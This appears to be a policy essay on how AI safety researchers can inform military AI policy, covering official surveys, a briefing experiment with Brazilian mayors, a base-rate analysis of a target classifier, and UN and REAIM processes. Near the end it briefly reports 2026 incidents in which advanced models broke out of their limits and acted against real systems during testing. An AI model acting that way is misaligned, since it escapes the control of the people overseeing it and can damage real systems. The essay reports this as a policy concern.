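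Most officials in both surveys said research gave them intellectual background. Only 13% in the first and 24% in the second said they applied it directly. Background influence rarely produces a sentence that anyone can trace to the research, so it would usually fail the tests of influence described earlier. About 80% of officials in the second survey also thought it at least somewhat important to seek out research as external support for a policy, so some officials who call a researcher have probably already chosen a policy.

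In an experiment in the second survey, TRIP told each official that 52%, 74% or 93% of international relations experts, a figure chosen at random, had concluded that an unnamed policy would benefit the United States. The share who said this would make them more likely to support the policy was 27%, 56% and 77% respectively. This gives AI safety researchers a reason to start with a narrow claim that nearly all of them accept, such as that a recognition system's accuracy depends on where it is used, before making a broader one that divides them. But the officials were only predicting their own reactions, and the question did not involve giving up a weapon.

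These results apply only partly to defence policy. The respondents were all American and were asked about social science. In 2011 only 15% thought the natural, physical, biological or computational sciences very useful to policymakers. Avey and Desch also excluded posts that mainly involved legal counsel, so their survey is a poor guide to what the lawyers who review weapons want. Good Authority, a political science site, pointed out that the respondents were mostly senior and from the Defense Department, although junior officials often use scholarship too. Junior officials may even be the better audience, since the 2014 article, in a passage quoted by LSE (2014), found that the gap between scholars' aspirations and officials' needs was widest at the top of government.

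*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners between April and July 2026. In their written answers, many complained that the government lacked the expertise to judge AI and relied on the companies that sell it. Some said that officials had no independent way to test a system before using it for a critical military task. These answers suggest a demand for technical advice from people with no commercial interest in the systems. However, the respondents may be more worried than an ordinary procurement officer. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

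### What changed when mayors heard the evidence

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with Brazilian mayors rather than only asking officials what they thought. They worked with an association of municipalities that was holding a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly chose 881 of the study's 1,818 municipalities and invited their mayors to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to raise tax revenue. A local instructor presented the results of several randomised trials, showed a template letter and handed out a short policy brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

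Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities were using reminders, and attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about zero and 21 points. Most invited mayors did not attend, so inviting 100 mayors led to only about four more municipalities using reminders.

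In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues let 764 municipal officials buy the results of studies on early childhood programmes with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. The officials gave up tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. About three quarters then changed their estimates of how well such a programme would work. They gave more weight to large studies, but no more to studies from poorer countries than to American ones. In a different choice experiment, Nakajima found that policymakers did prefer evidence from places like their own. It is therefore unclear how much more a defence ministry would trust a test in the terrain where its army expects to fight, but such a test would be more informative anyway.

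A 45-minute briefing would probably have less effect on a government's position on autonomous weapons than on whether mayors send reminder letters. A mayor can send the letters without asking another government, and hardly anyone objects to them. A new position on autonomous weapons needs the agreement of several ministries, and no randomised trials show which treaty wording protects civilians. Hjort and colleagues warn that a change of belief may not lead so readily to policies that cost more or are technically or politically harder. They also could not rule out that recommending the letters without presenting the evidence would have worked as well.

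The mayors heard about a specific measure from an organisation they trusted, shortly before they took office, and received a template they could use. The closest equivalent in defence is a change that one office can make on its own authority, such as a better test procedure, and the method is worth copying for changes of that size.

### Start with the decision

The first step is to find a decision that the research bears on and that somebody in a ministry can approve or refuse. For example, an official can decide whether to require suppliers to measure false alarms under field conditions, but a general aim such as "make military AI safer" doesn't give the official a decision to make.

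The next step is to find out who has authority over the issue. The official who speaks about a subject in Geneva often has no say over how the army tests its equipment. It helps to ask any official, "Who would have to agree to this sentence?", because the answer usually includes someone the researcher has not met.

| Decision | Who owns it | When to arrive | What to bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the delegation may support at the next GGE session | The foreign ministry's desk officer, with defence officials | Before the ministries agree on instructions | Two pages and a proposed paragraph |
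| Whether a new weapon passes its legal review | Military lawyers and test engineers | Before the purchase, and before major software updates | A test method and known failures |
| What an AI supplier must disclose | Procurement officials | Before the ministry invites bids | A contract clause and a way to check compliance |
| What a parliamentary inquiry recommends | The committee and its staff | Before the deadline for evidence | Answers to the committee's own questions |

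Much research can't be finished in time to inform a policy decision. In 2025, the UN asked for views on military AI on 12 February and reproduced those it received by 11 April. Two months is enough time to write up an old result but seldom enough to design and run an experiment, so researchers who want to meet such deadlines need to have findings ready beforehand. UNIDIR set a good example of tailoring work to a decision with a set date when it wrote a briefing note around this request to support the governments considering it.

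What researchers should give an official depends on what the official has to write next. A desk officer may be able to paste a paragraph into a draft, while a test engineer needs the data and code instead. A member of parliament may benefit most from one question that a minister will find hard to avoid. Researchers should back all of these with a full paper that a sceptical expert in the ministry can check.

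### Adviser, advocate or insider

A neutral adviser explains the evidence and the options without asking for a particular policy. The best argument for this role is access to officials. In both of the earlier surveys, 87% of officials thought scholars should contribute as informal advisers, more than chose any other role. Neutral institutes can also work for a series of governments with different views. UNIDIR (2026) reports that it has advised successive hosts of the international summits on responsible military AI. The drawback is that neutral advisers may have to stay silent on the question they understand best. A researcher who has concluded that a system is unsafe, but presents using it and not using it as two options, withholds the most useful part of the advice.

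Without advocates asking for a policy, officials might read the evidence and do nothing. In the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023), 72% of the American officials surveyed thought think-tank researchers should engage in public advocacy, but only about a third thought they should lobby Congress or the executive branch. These figures are rough because only 291 of the 3,579 people contacted replied.

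Advocacy makes evidence easier for opponents to discount and tempts advocates to overstate it. Stop Killer Robots told the UN in 2025 that AI systems "inevitably" reproduce society's biases and that this bias cannot be eliminated. A defence engineer can answer that ship-recognition software has no racial bias to eliminate. A measured difference in error rates between two groups of people would be harder to dismiss.

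Insiders, who work for the government, can see the classified reports that about two-thirds of officials in the 2011 survey called very important to their jobs. They are also present when a draft changes, as Scharre and Horowitz were at the Pentagon. But they cannot publish much of what they learn, and they have to work within aims that others set, so an insider who loses an argument about a weapon may have to help write the rules for using it.

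Researchers can change roles over a career, but holding two at once is difficult. A ministry that shares test failures in confidence with a neutral adviser will not do so again if the failures appear in a campaign leaflet. It is better to choose a role before the first meeting and tell the official which one.

Some researchers reject all this work because advising armed forces helps them deploy AI. They have a point. Suppose an army hesitates to use a recognition system because it raises too many false alarms. A safety researcher shows how to halve the false alarms, so the army buys a thousand units. Total harm rises even though each unit makes fewer mistakes. The researcher's involvement also makes the system look respectable.

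Researchers who help the army with an AI system usually argue that it would deploy the system anyway, with worse testing. This is sometimes true. The practitioners who told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues about missing test capacity, for example, were describing a government that was already buying AI. But anyone who works on a weapon can make the same argument, and it is hard to check. Refusing to help has also sometimes had an effect. Google's employees ended the company's part in Project Maven, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how easily a customer can turn to another supplier.

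Measuring a system's failures can lead a ministry to limit or cancel it, while fixing them will nearly always lead to more use. The distinction is imperfect because engineers can also use the measurements to decide what to repair. Researchers can still ask before a test whether the ministry will allow publication and what result would make it delay the system. If no result would cause a delay, the test cannot prevent anything and the objection is right.

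### From a test result to a submission

Suppose a company offers a ministry a target classifier, software that flags possible military vehicles in images. In tests, it detected 99% of real targets and wrongly flagged 1% of other objects. An official could easily misread these results to mean that a flag has a 99% chance of being right.

Now suppose the classifier examines 10,000 objects, of which only 10 are real targets. It will find 9.9 of the 10 on average. It will also flag 1% of the other 9,990 objects, which is 99.9 false alarms. The share of its flags that are right is therefore:

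9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) = 9.9 ÷ 109.8 ≈ 9%

The software is working properly, but false alarms outnumber correct flags because non-targets far outnumber targets. A much larger share of the same classifier's flags are correct where targets are common.

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
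| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |

A company that tests with equal numbers of tanks and tractors will get the result in the first row, but an army searching the countryside may get the result in the last. For half the flags to be correct with only 10 targets, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to test about 3,000 representative objects, even if none caused a false alarm.

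A second sensor could help. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 91% of the objects that both sensors flag will be real targets. But if half of the false alarms come from objects that fool both sensors, such as good decoys, the figure is only about 16%.

The ministry in this example is writing guidance on how to test such systems, and its test office will decide what the guidance requires. A submission to that office could fit on one page:

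Suppose a classifier detects 99% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. If 10 of the 10,000 objects it examines are targets, it will produce about 110 flags, and about 9% of them will be right. If half the objects were targets, 99% of the flags would be right. Both figures assume that the error rates are the same in the field as in the test. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and when only 9% of flags are right, a flag alone is not adequate verification. AI safety researchers could therefore propose this wording for policy: "Before a system that identifies targets enters service, the test office should test it with the proportion of targets to other objects expected where it will operate. Commanders should receive an estimate of how many of its identifications will be correct there." The classifier's test did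 not cover bad weather or decoys, and nobody can know exactly how many targets an area contains. It is also unclear how reliably operators would reject false flags, especially when they have little time.

The submission does not call for a ban because the finding alone does not support one. If trained analysts check every flag, the classifier has usefully reduced 10,000 objects to 110. If each flag triggers an attack, the system would strike about ten wrong objects for every right one. An operator who receives all 110 flags in an hour falls between these cases, with about 33 seconds for each flag. An advocate could use the same arithmetic to ask the ministry to prohibit attacks that no person has checked. That request would also depend on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the advocate should say so in the submission.

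### Current openings and their effects

The GGE, whose new mandate runs to the end of 2028, is the obvious place for proposals about weapons. For other military uses of AI, the main opportunity at the UN so far has been the Secretary-General's 2025 request for views. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), reproduces replies from 31 states, along with twelve from civil society, three from the scientific community and one from a company, Microsoft.

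The report's summary of opportunities, risks and proposals draws only on governments' replies, while outsiders' views appear in an annex. A researcher's point could therefore reach the summary only if a government also made it in its reply. This is a good reason for researchers to send a draft to a sympathetic ministry some weeks before sending it to the UN.

The classifier submission would have suited this report well, because governments listed target selection errors, poor testing and excessive trust in machines among their concerns. Nolan (2025) wrote to the UN about AI-enabled targeting on behalf of ICRAC. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* asked for attention to software that supports decisions to use force, and to technology with both civilian and military uses. In his conclusions, the Secretary-General warned about civilian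 AI entering the military domain. This matches the second request, but several governments had also raised civilian AI, so it is weak evidence that Ploughshares influenced him.

In the report, the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process on military AI. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, with the United States and Russia voting against. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the plan as three days in June 2026, open to academics and industry as well as governments. Some governments had wanted to go further and create a standing working group.

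The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are less formal and non-binding. The first was held in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul in 2024, where more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". Just Security found that the blueprint contained little detail on how to carry out its actions, and reported that the organisers of the third summit planned to focus on implementation.

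The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its 20 principles covered risk assessment, robust testing and training for people who operate military AI, and technical researchers can contribute to all three. But only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. A later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 countries, but still not the United States or China.

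*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The low number of signatories therefore does not show that governments disliked the technical content. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit. The list of 45 governments that signed is still useful for choosing which ministries to approach, since each government has said it favours robust testing and researchers can now ask how it tests its systems.

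Experts also had a formal role in the summits. The first summit led to an independent commission, GC REAIM, which published recommendations in September 2025 and sent its views to the UN in *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. It is easier to show that the commission had access than to show which ministry changed a procedure because of it.

Government AI institutes give technical researchers a role closer to the insider's. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in 2023. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. Both test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Their researchers can report directly to officials and examine models that outsiders cannot. The effect on defence policy is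 harder to see. In 2026 American practitioners were still complaining that their government could not test AI independently, so either the centre's work had not reached them or they thought it too limited.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report recommends no policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree with each other to use it. Researchers can contribute by writing or reviewing parts of it, or by publishing work that it cites. The report gives officials a shared reference, but it is difficult to name a military policy that changed because of it.

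ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, went directly to legislators. In May 2025 Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, published an account of briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians since late 2024, including members of both houses at Westminster and of the devolved legislatures. Few of them were up to date on AI or its risks. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed the group's call for binding rules.

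This is good evidence that briefings can win public statements of support, since most of these politicians had no earlier position to repeat. It is weaker evidence about the method, because the account comes from the campaign itself and has no comparison group like the mayors who received no invitation. Most supporters do not run a ministry. They can question ministers and amend bills, but the officials who write defence policy still need a separate approach.

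### How general-purpose AI differs from a weapon

A classifier performs one task, so a ministry can test it against a list of objects and state an error rate. A general-purpose model may summarise intelligence, write code and suggest targets, and no single error rate covers all three. A submission about such a model therefore has to name the task tested. It also has to give the model version and test date, because the supplier may replace the model while the ministry is still reviewing the submission.

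Companies also make many of the important decisions before any ministry is involved. They choose the training data and the safeguards, and they usually build the model for civilian customers. In the GGE, researchers could concentrate on governments because governments decide which weapons to buy. A company's safety team or a civilian regulator may make the decisions about general-purpose AI, and neither sends anyone to the GGE.

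The UN's institutions do not fit the technology well either. According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN handles the governance of military and civilian AI separately. Its new scientific panel of 40 experts covers only non-military uses, and the 2025 request on military AI focused on areas other than autonomous weapons. A civilian chatbot that helps an army choose targets could be relevant to all of these processes, and the officials running each one could leave it to another. Researchers may have to submit the same finding in several places.

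The largest difference is when the danger begins. People debating autonomous weapons mostly assume that harm may follow once a commander decides to activate a machine. Advanced general-purpose models can cause harm during testing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents, disclosed in July and August 2026, in which models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real systems. The best-known occurred while OpenAI was evaluating its own models, so a rule about human control on the battlefield would not have applied.

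Practitioners take this risk seriously but disagree about its size. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Respondents split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level abilities in every field. In written comments, several said no framework existed for acting on a warning.

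Filling that last gap is a more manageable task for researchers than settling the probability. They could help a government decide in advance which test result would count as a warning, who must receive it, and what that person may then stop. Officials who put the risk at 15% could agree on such a procedure with officials who put it at 75%, and they may want one quickly after an incident. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026, and by 3 August members of a House subcommittee had asked the company for a briefing. A researcher who began drafting a procedure on the day of the disclosure would have had less than two weeks to finish it.
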